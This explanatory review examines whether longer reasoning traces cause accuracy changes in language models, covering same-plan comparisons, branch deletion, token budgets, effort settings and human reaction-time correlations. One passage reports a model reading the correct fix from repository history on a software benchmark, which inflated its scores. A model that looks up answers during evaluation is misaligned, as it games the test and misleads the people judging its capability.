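When ρ is 0.7 and r is 0.4, the within-family slope is 50% of the true slope and the ordinary slope is 70% of it. In simulations of 2,000 pairs with these values, the coefficient on the family mean was significant in about 90% of samples, which researchers would usually read as evidence of confounding in the family. This coefficient is b_C in the Mundlak model, so the test for unequal slopes can also reject because of this shrinkage.

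A token count measures a trace's length exactly, but it measures the amount of reasoning with error, because two traces with the same reasoning can differ in how often they restate the question. This measurement error is a problem, in addition to the attempt-level causes, for anyone who interprets the slope as an effect of reasoning.

### Pairs that follow the same plan

One response, used in Wang and Reid's *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026), is to compare attempts at the same question that also take the same approach. They tested 25 models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and about 13 of those models on GSM8K.

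Each model answered every question many times at a temperature of 0.7. Wang and Reid then looked for pairs in which one trace had at least 1.5 times as many tokens as the other but followed the same plan. Software masked the numbers in both traces, and a Qwen model then judged whether the plans matched. On GSM8K, the traces also had to contain the same arithmetic operations in the same order of dependence. As a check, Claude Opus 4.8 also judged 6,065 pairs, including every pair with one right and one wrong answer. The outcome is the accuracy of the longer traces minus that of the shorter ones.

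In the raw data, length and accuracy correlated at −0.252 for Qwen3-4B in its thinking mode. With the plan held constant, the difference in accuracy was close to zero for most reasoning models. These are the results on MATH-500 in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| Models | Longer minus shorter, Qwen judge | Longer minus shorter, Opus judge |
|---|---|---|
| Independently trained reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
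| DeepSeek-R1-Distill models | +1.9 (+1.0 to +2.7) | +3.2 (+2.2 to +4.3) |
| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 (−1.6 to +2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

The correlation of −0.252 is for a single model, while the plan-matched figure of −0.005 is a difference in accuracy across 13 models, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much matching on plan reduced the effect. If we assume the model is right 80% of the time, correctness has a standard deviation of 0.4, and the correlation corresponds roughly to a loss of 10 percentage points for each standard deviation of length. That is far more than the half-point plan-matched difference, so the contrast is real. But the raw correlation may also reflect differences between questions. A cleaner test of the plan's role would compare same-plan pairs with different-plan pairs on the same question and with the same length ratio.

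The R1-Distill models are an exception, because their longer traces did slightly better on the same plan. Much of the evidence that longer attempts do worse comes from these same models, including some of Hassid and colleagues' data. If both results hold, longer traces from these models do worse overall but slightly better when the plan is held constant. Wang and Reid attribute the exception to the specific released weights, because models that other groups trained on the same base with the same teacher and recipe showed no gain.

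On GSM8K, longer traces also helped some models without reasoning training, by 7.9 points for Mistral-7B and 4.6 for Qwen3-0.6B with thinking turned off. On MATH-500, the result for such models depends on the judge (see the table), so it is safer to leave the question open.

### What the extra tokens contain

Wang and Reid next used a labelling model to sort the additional text in each longer trace into ten categories, such as restating, elaborating and checking. They did not tell the model which trace was right. Restatement and elaboration were no more common in pairs where the longer trace was right than in pairs where it was wrong. Checking was more common when the longer trace was right, both for the R1-Distill models and for the independent reasoning models. A second labeller and two analyses based on word counts gave similar results.

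This suggests that checking improves accuracy, but an attempt-level cause could produce the same pattern. When an attempt reaches the right answer, the model can substitute it back into the problem and confirm that it works. An attempt that ends in a wrong answer may get stuck before there is anything to check. Successful attempts would then contain more checking even if the checking changed none of their answers.

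### Does matching on the plan remove too much?

Suppose a model starts a geometry problem with coordinates, makes no progress, and then solves it with similar triangles. A shorter attempt stops after the coordinates and guesses. The extra length helped because it let the model change its plan, but a judge would reject the pair because the two attempts followed different plans. Length can also do harm this way, if a model with a sound approach keeps going and abandons it for a worse one. Matching on plan leaves both effects out of the comparison.

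The plan a judge reads in a finished trace depends partly on how long the attempt lasted. Comparing traces with the same plan therefore adjusts for a variable on the causal path, a problem that also came up earlier with trace length. The comparison estimates the effect of spending more words on one approach, which is narrower than the effect of letting a model reason for longer.

Matching may also push the difference towards zero because two traces with the same operations and the same line of argument will usually reach the same answer. If 95% of same-plan pairs were both right or both wrong, the difference could not exceed 5 points in either direction, however much length affected the choice of plan. A serious reasoning error may change the plan, so matching could exclude many of the failures that matter most.

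We would expect a near-zero result if confusion causes both long traces and errors, but also if long reasoning causes errors by leading models to abandon good plans. The result is strong evidence against the idea that tokens are harmful in themselves, since the longer traces in these pairs had at least 50% more tokens and were almost as accurate.

### Rewriting the same reasoning

Wang and Reid's second study is an experiment that changes the wording of a trace while trying to keep the reasoning the same. A model writes a trace, then either the same model or Qwen3-32B rewrites it in concise and verbose versions. A concise version might contain only "6 + 8 = 14", while a verbose one explains in a full sentence that someone with six toys gets eight more. An algorithm (for arithmetic) and a language model check that each version preserves the steps. The tested model then reads the question and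 one version, with the numbers masked, and completes "The answer is".

Verbose versions did better in 25 of 32 combinations of four models and eight benchmarks, counting a combination if at least one of the two checks gave a positive difference. That criterion is generous, because both checks applied to 20 of the combinations, which gave those two chances to pass. If each check were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the other, about 21 of the 32 would pass (0.75 × 20 + 0.5 × 12). The sizes of the differences are more informative. They were usually 1 to 4 percentage points when the language model did the checking, and many of the intervals include zero. Some effects were large, in both directions. Verbose versions raised OLMo-2-7B's accuracy by 27.6 points on a task of joining letters from words, and lowered Qwen3-30B's by 20.6 points on a task of tracking coin flips.

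Content clearly mattered much more than length in a related experiment that separates words from reasoning more clearly. Wang and Reid padded concise worked solutions to GSM8K problems with fluent text that contained no reasoning. Across six models, the padding changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. Properly explained solutions of similar length gave higher accuracy than the padded ones on every model, by 2 to 25 points. Replacing a correct step with an incorrect one lowered accuracy by 5 to 20 points.

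They also masked every number in the rewritten traces, and the advantage of the verbose versions grew to a median of 3.24 times its original size. Some of this growth is to be expected, because masking removes more of the information in a concise trace. "6 + 8 = 14" becomes three placeholders and some symbols, while the words in a verbose trace still show who gained or lost what.

In all of these experiments, the tested model reads a finished trace. The experiments show how text affects the answer that follows it, but not what happens when a model writes for longer and has more opportunities to find or make a mistake.

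### Choosing among 64 attempts

Feng and colleagues ran two tests to check whether the correlation was causal. Both build on the failed-step fraction, the share of a trace's steps that lie in abandoned branches. To compute it, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a diagram of connected steps and mark the steps in failed attempts. A branch counts as failed only if the model gave up on it, so a trace can have a failed-step fraction of zero and still end in a wrong answer that the model never questioned.

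For the first test, Feng and colleagues drew 64 attempts at each question in AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond and submitted only the one with the lowest failed-step fraction. This improved accuracy over a random choice for every model on both sets, by roughly 5 to 13 percentage points on AIME. Choosing the shortest attempt helped less. Claude did not see the correct answers and was the weakest of the models on AIME, so it probably did not just recognise the right solutions. The error bars for AIME are probably too small, though, because the team resampled the 64 attempts but not the 30 problems.

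They describe this as causal evidence because they intervened on the rule that picks the answer. But the intervention doesn't change the traces. It shows that the rule causes better answers to be submitted, and a rule based on any property that predicts correctness would do the same, even if that property has no effect on correctness.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of a model's attempts at a question start well, take 3,000 tokens and are right 80% of the time. The other half start badly, take 6,000 tokens and are right 30% of the time. A random attempt is right 55% of the time, and choosing a short one raises this to 80%. Now suppose every attempt is capped at 3,000 tokens. The attempts that started well are unaffected, but the others are cut off halfway through. If none of those has found the answer by then, accuracy falls to 40%. Choosing short attempts helps here because they are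 the ones that started well, and shortening a bad attempt doesn't improve its start.

### Deleting failed branches

Feng and colleagues' second test does change the traces. They took 80 wrong attempts at HARP problems by DeepSeek-R1 and 160 by GPT-oss 120B, and had Claude find where a failed branch began. They then made three versions of the trace up to the end of that branch: one with the branch left in, one with it deleted, and one with a short summary in its place. The model continued each version eight times, with no token limit. They did this separately for the first and the last failed branch, for 11,520 continuations in all. The figures are the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer:

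| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| GPT-oss 120B, first | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| GPT-oss 120B, last | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Deleting the abandoned branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. The traces with and without the branch share the same question and preceding text, so a wrong first step or an earlier misreading can't explain the gap. This is much better evidence than selection that something in a long trace causes errors. Even after a model abandons an idea, it is more likely to fail if the idea's text remains in its context.

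Deleting a branch removes both its content and its length, and replacing it with a summary gives some idea of which matters. For DeepSeek-R1, a summary was nearly as good as deletion, so a brief mention of the failed approach did little harm. For GPT-oss 120B's first branch, the summary recovered only about 1.5 of the 8.4 points, so even a brief mention seems to have been enough to mislead the model. Replacing the branch with the same amount of neutral text would properly separate the effects of length and content. Wang and Reid's padding had little effect, but their traces were only about a hundred words long, so the result may not hold for thousands of tokens.

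The size of the gain applies only to failed attempts. Feng and colleagues edited only incorrect traces, but correct traces can contain abandoned branches too. Branches in failed attempts are likely to be worse than average, because those a model recovers from more easily end up in correct attempts, which the sample excludes. Deleting a typical branch would therefore probably help less, and could hurt if the model learned something from the branch's failure.

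The deletion results support removing a dead end and letting the model continue from the point before it. This differs from limiting length, because the model can still continue at any length afterwards.

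## What happens when the experimenter sets the reasoning length?

An experimenter can also set a reasoning budget before the model writes anything, using a token limit, an instruction about length or an effort setting. A wrong first step can't affect a budget that is already set, and neither can the question's difficulty if every question gets every budget. Comparing budgets therefore removes the confounding that remains when researchers compare natural attempts at the same question.

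### The effect of a budget and the effect of tokens

An experiment of this kind estimates

p(correct | do(budget = b), model, question)

This is the chance that the model answers the question correctly when the experimenter sets the budget to b. The "do", from Pearl's causal notation, marks a value that someone sets rather than observes. To estimate the effect of raising the budget from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, the experimenter runs the same questions several times under both budgets and subtracts the accuracy at 2,000 from the accuracy at 8,000. Every attempt counts under its assigned budget, even if the model ignored it.

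A developer choosing a setting needs this number, but it doesn't measure the effect of the tokens the model used, because a model with a budget of 8,000 tokens may stop at 3,000. Sorting the attempts by actual length doesn't isolate that effect either, because it reintroduces confounding from wrong turns, loops and everything else that makes one attempt longer than another.

*Free Energy Heuristics* shows how much the choice can matter. It asked seven models for no reasoning, for about 3, 7 or 15 steps, or for as many steps as they liked. The registered main comparison used the assigned length, because the number of steps a model writes depends partly on how the attempt is going. On questions with no settled answer, asking for reasoning lowered accuracy by 17.3 points, while a simple analysis of the steps actually written pointed the other way. (Accuracy is an odd measure for questions with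 no settled answer, but the reversal doesn't depend on that.)

### Budgets as instruments

An economist who wanted the effect of the tokens themselves might use the assigned budget as an instrument, meaning something that shifts the cause of interest and has no other connection with the outcome. The estimate is a ratio:

effect per token = (difference in accuracy between budgets) / (difference in mean length between budgets)

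If the larger budget adds 1,000 tokens on average and raises accuracy by 2 points, the ratio is 2 points per 1,000 tokens. This ratio is an average that gives more weight to questions whose traces respond more to the budget. The method requires that the budget changes length and affects accuracy only through length. Economists call the second requirement the exclusion restriction.

Token budgets often barely change the length of a model's reasoning. Carlon and colleagues announced limits from 512 to 16,384 tokens to Qwen3-14B, a 32-fold range, and its median trace on GPQA Diamond grew only from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925. Dividing by a difference that small would turn a chance gap of one point in accuracy into an apparent effect of more than 5 points per 1,000 tokens. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a request for 256 tokens produced 433 on average, and that Qwen3 models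 wrote less than generous budgets allowed. Accuracy was also flat, but this is little evidence about the value of reasoning because its length hardly changed.

Carlon and colleagues also have some evidence on why compliance is so poor. On GPQA Diamond, they could use Qwen3-14B's internal states at the end of the prompt to identify which of four budgets the prompt contained, with about 94% accuracy. After reasoning began, accuracy was mostly no better than chance. The model seems to encode the budget but make little use of it while reasoning.

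It is sensible to check that the model followed the length instruction before interpreting accuracy. *Mind the Cap* (2026) required the budget instruction to shorten the median response by at least 30%. Qwen met this threshold, with reductions of 34–43%, but Llama-3.1-8B's reductions were only 2.4–9.3%. Two of the Llama accuracy differences were statistically significant. The paper rightly does not treat them as effects of length, though they may be real effects of the instruction's wording.

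The exclusion restriction is harder to defend. The budget prompt in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) also contained words such as "think harder" or "ultrathink" and told the model that it must use all of its thinking tokens. The 15-step prompt in *Free Energy Heuristics* asked for "multiple angles", which the shorter prompts did not. Suppose this wording alone raises accuracy by 3 points and the additional 1,000 tokens lower it by 1 point. Accuracy then rises by 2 points, so the ratio gives a positive effect for the tokens, even though they lowered accuracy.

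Effort settings can change even more. Carlon and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess whether a gpt-oss trace came from low, medium or high effort. It was right 70% of the time from the first 64 tokens alone, so the traces differ well before their lengths do. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested GPT-5.6-sol on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks whose original version left the correct fix in the project's history. The model read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. After they removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Some of the apparent benefit of more reasoning therefore probably came from looking up the answer.

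"Effort" also refers to quite different mechanisms. According to Sun and colleagues, gpt-oss learned to follow effort keywords in its system prompt, Kimi K3's training penalised attempts that exceeded a token budget, and Qwen3 enforces a budget by interrupting the reasoning. The same increase in effort may therefore mean different things in different models.

Some changes in behaviour are part of how extra length has its effect. In *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance* (2025), an example trace with a small budget has no reflection, while one with a larger budget includes double-checking. If the checking needs the extra tokens, it counts as part of the effect of length. But if a prompt makes the model check more at any length, the ratio can't separate the effect of checking from the effect of extra tokens. The effect of the assigned budget is valid in both cases, so it is the safer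 number to report.

### What each method holds fixed

All of these methods keep the model and question the same, but they differ in what else stays the same:

| Method | What else stays the same | What can change besides length |
|---|---|---|
| Length instruction | Sampling settings | Wording of the prompt, approach from the first token |
| Effort setting | The user's prompt | System prompt or trained mode, approach, use of tools |
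| Hard cap | Prompt and reasoning up to the cap | Unfinished attempts fail or have to answer early |
| Forced continuation | Reasoning up to the model's own stopping point | A cue to continue, which may suggest that the answer is wrong |
| Truncation of a finished trace | The particular attempt, including any wrong first step | The model must answer from an incomplete argument |

A hard cap on reasoning length gives the cleanest comparison if the model doesn't know about the cap and has to answer when it reaches it. If unfinished attempts count as wrong instead, the cap measures whether the model finished in time. A cap can't show what happens past the point where the model would stop on its own, so to study that, the experimenter has to force the model to continue.

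*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how models interpret "some" and "or", separates changes of thinking budget from changes of mode, such as switching thinking off, and bases its claims about the amount of thinking on the budget changes. This distinction is useful, but the paper also counts natural samples sorted by length among the comparisons that change only the number of thinking tokens. Those samples can differ in anything that varies between attempts, so they don't belong with comparisons in which the experimenter caps the budget.

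### Natural and assigned lengths on the same tasks

Gema and colleagues ran both kinds of comparison on the same tasks. In the natural setup, they drew five responses per question without mentioning a budget, ranked them by length and averaged the accuracy at each rank. In the controlled setup, they assigned budgets, ran each budget three times and grouped the responses by requested budget rather than actual length. Both setups hold the question constant, but the experimenter assigns the length only in the controlled one.

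Apart from some questions about self-preservation, the tasks test accuracy. Two of them ask the model to count a couple of objects, such as an apple and an orange, after reading irrelevant mathematics or Python code. The answer is always 2. Another task is to predict students' grades from their habits, and the last consists of zebra puzzles, in which the model works out from clues which properties belong together. The table shows how performance changed as reasoning grew longer, for some of the nine models:

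| Task | Model | Assigned budgets | Natural lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, mathematical distractors | Claude Opus 4 | Fell | Fell |
| Counting, mathematical distractors | DeepSeek-R1 | No clear change | Fell |
| Counting, mathematical distractors | Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B | Rose | Fell |
| Counting, Python distractors | Claude Opus 4 | Fell | Fell |
| Counting, Python distractors | o3 | Rose | Mixed |
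| Grades, no examples given | Claude Opus 4 | Fell | No clear change |
| Zebra puzzles | Claude Opus 4 | Rose | Fell |
| Zebra puzzles | o3 | No clear change | Fell |

DeepSeek-R1 shows the largest disagreement between setups. With five mathematical distractors, its accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest responses to 30% for the longest, but only in the natural setup. Most likely, R1 sometimes kept reasoning about a distractor, which made the response both long and wrong.

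Differences between the setups could also contribute. The requested budgets changed reasoning length only modestly, so the controlled setup may not have reached the lengths at which R1 failed. But R1's accuracy did fall with larger budgets on a variant in which trivial questions resembled famous paradoxes, which makes it less likely that the budgets were too weak to affect R1.

The opposite signs for Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B are easier to reconcile. Their accuracy improved between no reasoning and a little reasoning, then levelled off. Every response in the natural setup includes reasoning, so that setup covers a different part of the curve.

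Claude Opus 4 provides the best evidence that a larger budget can itself lower accuracy. In both setups, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to around 85–90% with mathematical distractors. The instruction to use every token could have caused part of this drop, so Gema and colleagues also tried a prompt telling the model it did not need to use the whole budget. Accuracy still fell, although the drop on the Python version was smaller.

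On the zebra puzzles, all nine models did worse in their longer natural responses. With assigned budgets, the paper's summary table lists four models as improving and five as noisy. (The main text describes R1 as clearly declining here, but the appendix calls its trend flat to noisy.) Gema and colleagues suggest that an explicit budget may discourage unfocused exploration. It seems at least as plausible that the longer natural responses did worse because the models had made a mistake and kept reasoning to fix it. The paper reports that in the longest responses, models often tried to resolve contradictions, and a contradiction in a solvable puzzle usually means that an earlier deduction or guess was wrong.

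Comparing responses whose length the model chose can also understate the harm from longer reasoning. Without example students, Opus 4 predicted grades less accurately as its reasoning budget grew, but when it chose its own reasoning length, its accuracy showed no clear trend with length. With more reasoning, its predictions depended less on study hours, which correlate with actual grades at 0.73, and more on sleep and stress. Giving it examples largely fixed the problem.

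Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to make longer reasoning fail. On standard arithmetic benchmarks such as GSM8K, the models stayed accurate as they reasoned for longer. Their results therefore show that a larger reasoning budget can reduce accuracy, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

### The inverted U

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, argue that accuracy generally rises and then falls as a chain of thought gets longer. Their strongest evidence comes from small GPT-2 models that they trained to add numbers. A control token before each solution set how many additions the model performed per step, so the experimenters could choose between many easy steps and a few hard ones. On problems with 24 additions, one model gave these results:

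| Additions per step | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 96% |
| 4 | 6 | 95% |
| 3 | 8 | 94% |
| 2 | 12 | 89% |
| 1 | 24 | 68% |

These figures show only the falling side of the curve. Across a wider range of step sizes, very short solutions did worse too, and the best number of steps was higher for harder problems and lower for larger models.

Wu and colleagues explain the shape with a simple model. Let T be the number of additions, N the number of steps and M the largest calculation that the language model can handle in one step. C is the hardest problem it has trained for, and α is a constant. Accuracy is then

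A(N) = α[(1 − T/C)(1 − T/(NM))]^N

The first factor is the chance of setting up the next step correctly, and the second is the chance of calculating it correctly, which rises as the steps get smaller. But every additional step can also go wrong. With α = 1, T/C = 0.01 and T/M = 0.5, accuracy is 50% with one step, 56% with four and 49% with twenty. If the problem is twice as long, the best number of steps rises from four to six.

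In this model, an error is always fatal and the language model never corrects one. This works well for a fixed calculation divided into steps, but much of a modern reasoning trace consists of checking and trying alternatives. Those steps can repair errors, so the formula may not describe their effect.

The evidence from ordinary language models is much weaker. Wu and colleagues varied reasoning length indirectly, by showing each model worked examples at three levels of complexity and drawing 20 solutions per level for every question. They avoided requesting a length because a model might pad its answer, and avoided a hard cap because it would cut off long answers. Comparing accuracy across the three sets of examples would have preserved the experiment. But the analysis groups solutions by the number of steps they actually contain, so differences between attempts can again confound the result.

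On the hardest MATH problems, the best length fell from 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 4 for the 72-billion-parameter one. For the largest model, the longest solutions were up to 40 points less accurate than those of the best length. However, the solutions of different lengths answered different questions, according to the paper's appendix. The longest group probably had more hard questions, so part of the gap is likely a between-instance effect.

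The paper also reports that the best length for each question correlates with difficulty at 0.57 for the smallest model. But choosing the most accurate length group is unreliable when each group contains few solutions. If accuracy were 50% at every length, and a question's 60 solutions were split evenly into ten groups by length, the most accurate group would average about 80% by chance. Harder questions also tend to have longer solutions overall, so even a randomly chosen group would usually be longer for a harder question. The correlation could therefore appear even if no length were actually best.

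### Cutting a trace into tenths

Truncation can show whether the later parts of a trace help or harm that particular attempt. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut finished traces at every tenth of their length and made the model choose an answer from each partial trace. They tested three Qwen3 models and two gpt-oss models on multiple-choice questions.

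Accuracy generally rose as the models received more of their own traces. On GPQA Diamond, it rose from 31–42% with no reasoning to 49–73% with the full trace, depending on the model. But Qwen3-8B's accuracy dropped over the last tenth of the trace, because its traces often ended with a formatting command that pushed the forced answer towards option A.

The gains came from the content of the traces. When random tokens replaced a trace of the same length, accuracy was between 3.9 points below and 4.2 points above the no-reasoning baseline. A trace from another question often lowered accuracy. Shuffling the original tokens left a gain of 0.3 to 10.8 points, compared with 18.1 to 33.1 for the intact trace.

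Longer full traces were nevertheless less accurate across questions. Differences in difficulty could produce this pattern even if reasoning raised accuracy on every question.

On GPQA Diamond, 7–11% of questions went from right with no reasoning to wrong with the full trace, as did 4–5% on the broader MMLU-Pro benchmark. GPQA has only four options, so some of the initial right answers must have been lucky guesses, and the share of questions where reasoning replaced a sound answer with a wrong one is probably smaller.

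Truncating a single trace keeps a wrong first step constant across lengths, which comparisons between attempts can't do. But the results describe a model that wasn't told its reasoning would be cut short, and a model given a limit in advance might organise its reasoning differently. Cutting at tenths of the trace also requires knowing its final length, so it can't be used as a stopping rule while the model is still writing.

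Carlon and colleagues tested more directly whether further reasoning helps. They took partial Qwen3-14B traces from attempts that had ended in wrong answers. The model answered correctly 20–30% of the time when it answered immediately and 27–38% of the time after a long continuation, depending on the benchmark and where the trace was cut. The extra reasoning helped somewhat, but 36–56% of the continuations still ended with the original wrong answer.

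### Reasoning to a deadline

In their main experiment, Carlon and colleagues tested which budget or effort setting gives the best answer when time runs out. The outcome depends on both the setting and when someone demands an answer. They compared pairs of runs on the same question at the same number of tokens and recorded whether each run had already finished.

On this test, low- and medium-effort gpt-oss runs were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate when they finished than high-effort runs stopped at the same length. The lower-effort run's finishing point set the length for each comparison, so the result doesn't show that lower-effort reasoning is better token for token. At a fixed 512 tokens, most of the lower-effort advantage came from pairs in which that run had finished and the high-effort run had not. When both were still reasoning, the differences were small and inconsistent. High-effort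 runs could still be more accurate if allowed to finish.

Asking Qwen3-14B to be concise and answer early had a different effect, raising its accuracy on MMLU-Pro at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. Accuracy was also 2.7 points higher among pairs in which neither run had finished, so the instruction seems to have improved the reasoning as well as shortening it. The 2.7-point gain is less certain than the overall gain because that subset excludes every question on which either run stopped early. By 2,048 tokens, the benefit was too small to distinguish from zero.

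A plot of final accuracy against length would not show these differences. With the same model and questions, someone who needs an answer within 512 tokens should probably choose low effort, while someone with no such limit may prefer high effort.

### Budget results on newer models

Effort experiments from 2026 do not show a consistent benefit or cost. *CaveBench* (2026) tests physical reasoning from images, with the same 200 questions at low and high effort. *Bench the Weights* (2026) gives AI agents 25 minutes to repair a faulty neural network, and *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests close visual inspection. Scores are percentages:

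| Benchmark | Model | Lower effort | Higher effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CaveBench* | Sol | 59.5 (low) | 74.0 (high) |
| *CaveBench* | Gemini | 15.5 (low) | 8.0 (high) |
| *Bench the Weights* | Gemini 4 Neon | 37 (medium) | 25 (extra high) |
| *Bench the Weights* | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 17 (low) | 25 (extra high) |
| *Bench the Weights* | GPT-6.2 Sol | 49 (low) | 50 (extra high) |
| *An Exam for Active Observers* | GPT-5.5 | 2.4 (none) | 10.6 (extra high) |

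The *Bench the Weights* figures come from only nine problems, and two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 at the same effort scored 18% and 28%. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 35% at medium effort, far below both its low and extra-high scores, which looks more like noise than a real dip. The time limit also affects the scores, since an agent that deliberates for longer has less time for repairs. *CaveBench* is larger, but its results for individual types of apparatus are based on only ten questions each.

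More effort clearly helps on some tasks. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) has models find a sequence in a long text, and accuracy drops sharply with little or no reasoning. But on the visual tasks, Fable 5 was no more accurate at 31 times the cost per question. If a model can't extract the relevant detail from an image, further reasoning can do little to improve its answer.

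*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports both patterns for one model. Raising the effort setting increased accuracy smoothly on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, knowledge and code. When the model worked as a coding agent, higher effort always produced more tokens, but success levelled off or dipped at some intermediate settings. Compliance with the setting was good in both cases, so a weak instrument doesn't explain the difference.

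Sun and colleagues compared results on individual tasks for eight models. When GPT-5.6-sol went from high to extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before. Each task had only one run per setting, so luck alone would produce some losses. In a check on another benchmark with four runs per task, losses occurred about as often as chance would predict. The counts are therefore poor evidence that extra effort hurt performance on the tasks the model lost.

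The 2025 results already varied by model. In *BeyondBench* (2025), GPT-5-nano's accuracy rose from 52% to 96% between minimal and high reasoning, GPT-5 and o3 gained at most 3 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 90% to 88%. The newer experiments support the claim that the effect varies by model better than they support a general claim that longer reasoning lowers accuracy, or that accuracy rises and then falls in the same way on all tasks. They use different tasks from Gema and colleagues, so they don't show whether current models would still miscount an apple and an orange when given a larger reasoning budget.

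## Do humans and reasoning models spend effort in the same way?

Psychologists often use reaction time as a sign of how demanding a question is. Trace length is a rough counterpart for models, and several researchers have found that models write more on the questions that people take longer to answer. This between-instance result suggests that the same questions are demanding for both, but not that people and models persist with the same kinds of attempt or reason by the same process.

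### Human seconds and model tokens

Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues started the current debate with *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, published in the journal PNAS in 2025. They gave the same problems to people and to DeepSeek-R1. The seven tasks were arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, a second logic task, relational reasoning, intuitive reasoning about short everyday scenes, and ARC, in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The team counted the model's tokens instead of timing it because, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, a model's processing time depends mostly on its hardware.

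According to a summary by de Varda (2025), the correlation between trace length and human reaction time averaged 0.57 within a task. It was 0.97 across the averages for the seven tasks and 0.92 across all the individual problems. Five other open-weight reasoning models gave similar results.

The 0.97 is the most striking of these numbers but probably the least informative. It comes from seven points, with arithmetic at one end and ARC at the other. If the tasks were a random sample of possible tasks, the usual 95% interval would be about 0.80 to 0.996. The tasks also differ in much more than how much thinking they require. An ARC puzzle takes longer to read than a sum, and people have to edit a grid to enter their answer, which takes time even when they already know it.

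The 0.92 mostly reflects the same differences between tasks. Robinson's formula for correlations within and between areas applies here too, with tasks in place of areas. If the same share of the variance in reaction time and in trace length lies between tasks, and the within-task correlation is 0.57, then that share has to be about seven eighths to produce 0.92:

0.125 × 0.57 + 0.875 × 0.97 = 0.92

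The most important figure is therefore 0.57. It holds the task constant, and it is high for two such different systems. But it still compares different questions, so it can't show whether a person's slow attempts at a question have anything in common with a model's long attempts at the same question.

### Three objections

PNAS published three critical letters in 2026, each with a reply from de Varda and colleagues.

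Marin Dujmović objected that similar behaviour doesn't imply a similar mechanism. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) describes the argument as an analogy between a bird and a car. Presumably both take longer to travel farther, though one flies and the other drives. De Varda and colleagues replied that the match in effort is a regularity worth explaining, and that they had not claimed a shared algorithm. The two sides agree on most of this, but Dujmović had some reason to object, since according to MIT News the team concluded that reasoning models have, in at least one important way, "a human-like approach to thinking".

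In the second letter, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) changed how much gpt-oss-120b reasoned on six of the tasks, and in one condition removed the reasoning trace entirely. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six. They argue that if the correlations reflected similar reasoning, more tokens should have helped the model and fewer should have hurt it. They also compared 12 sums and found that people took longer over double-digit sums than single-digit ones, while the model wrote about as much for both.

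This is good evidence that the model didn't need a long trace to answer most of these problems. It is weaker evidence against the correlation itself, because traces can be longer on harder problems even if the extra length isn't what makes the answers right. On arithmetic, for example, all the reasoning models in the PNAS data answer every problem correctly, so extra tokens can't improve their accuracy. A person also takes longer to add 47 and 85 than to add 4 and 5, but wouldn't become noticeably more accurate by taking even longer.

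Vankov and colleagues suggest that developers train models on data in which harder problems have longer worked solutions, so the models may simply reproduce that pattern. De Varda and colleagues replied that traces are linked to accuracy and grow with several kinds of arithmetic complexity. The training explanation is also harder to apply to the many reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, that developers train partly by rewarding correct answers rather than by having them copy solutions.

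Models that only copy seem to match people less well. Hu and Wang cite an earlier study, by Hu's team, of models trained to imitate another model's reasoning traces. The average correlation with human reaction times was 0.64 for the original models and 0.34 for the imitators. If imitation fully explained the match with people, we would expect the imitators' correlation to be higher. Still, 0.34 is well above zero, and rewards for correct answers could also teach a model to write more whenever a question looks hard.

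Yueqing Hu, first author of *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, wrote the third letter. Hu argued that a reasoning trace may be scaffolding, text that helps the model produce its next tokens without recording the computation behind them. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace doesn't need to be a transparent record of the computation, and that people's descriptions of their own thinking aren't transparent either. De Varda had already told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right.

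The reply works for the correlation, since an unfaithful trace can still be longer on harder questions. It works less well for the word "cost", because a token count is only a rough measure of the amount of reasoning.

### Changing the effort setting

Hu and Wang tested whether the match between people and models depends on how much a model reasons. They ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort on the same tasks, leaving out ARC. The correlation across task averages was 0.89 at every setting, and the average correlation within tasks (on a transformed scale) was 0.570, 0.567 and 0.562, respectively.

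However, the effort setting barely changed the length of the traces. On arithmetic, mean length was about the same at high and low effort (a ratio of about 1.0), and on the other tasks the changes were small compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang had written in their methods that a stable correlation would be uninformative if the setting failed to change trace length, so by that standard most of the result is uninformative.

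Even a setting that worked might have left the correlation alone. Suppose high effort made every trace exactly three times as long. Hu and Wang correlate the logarithms of trace length and reaction time, and multiplying every length by three only adds the same constant to every logarithm:

Corr(log 3C, log RT) = Corr(log C, log RT)

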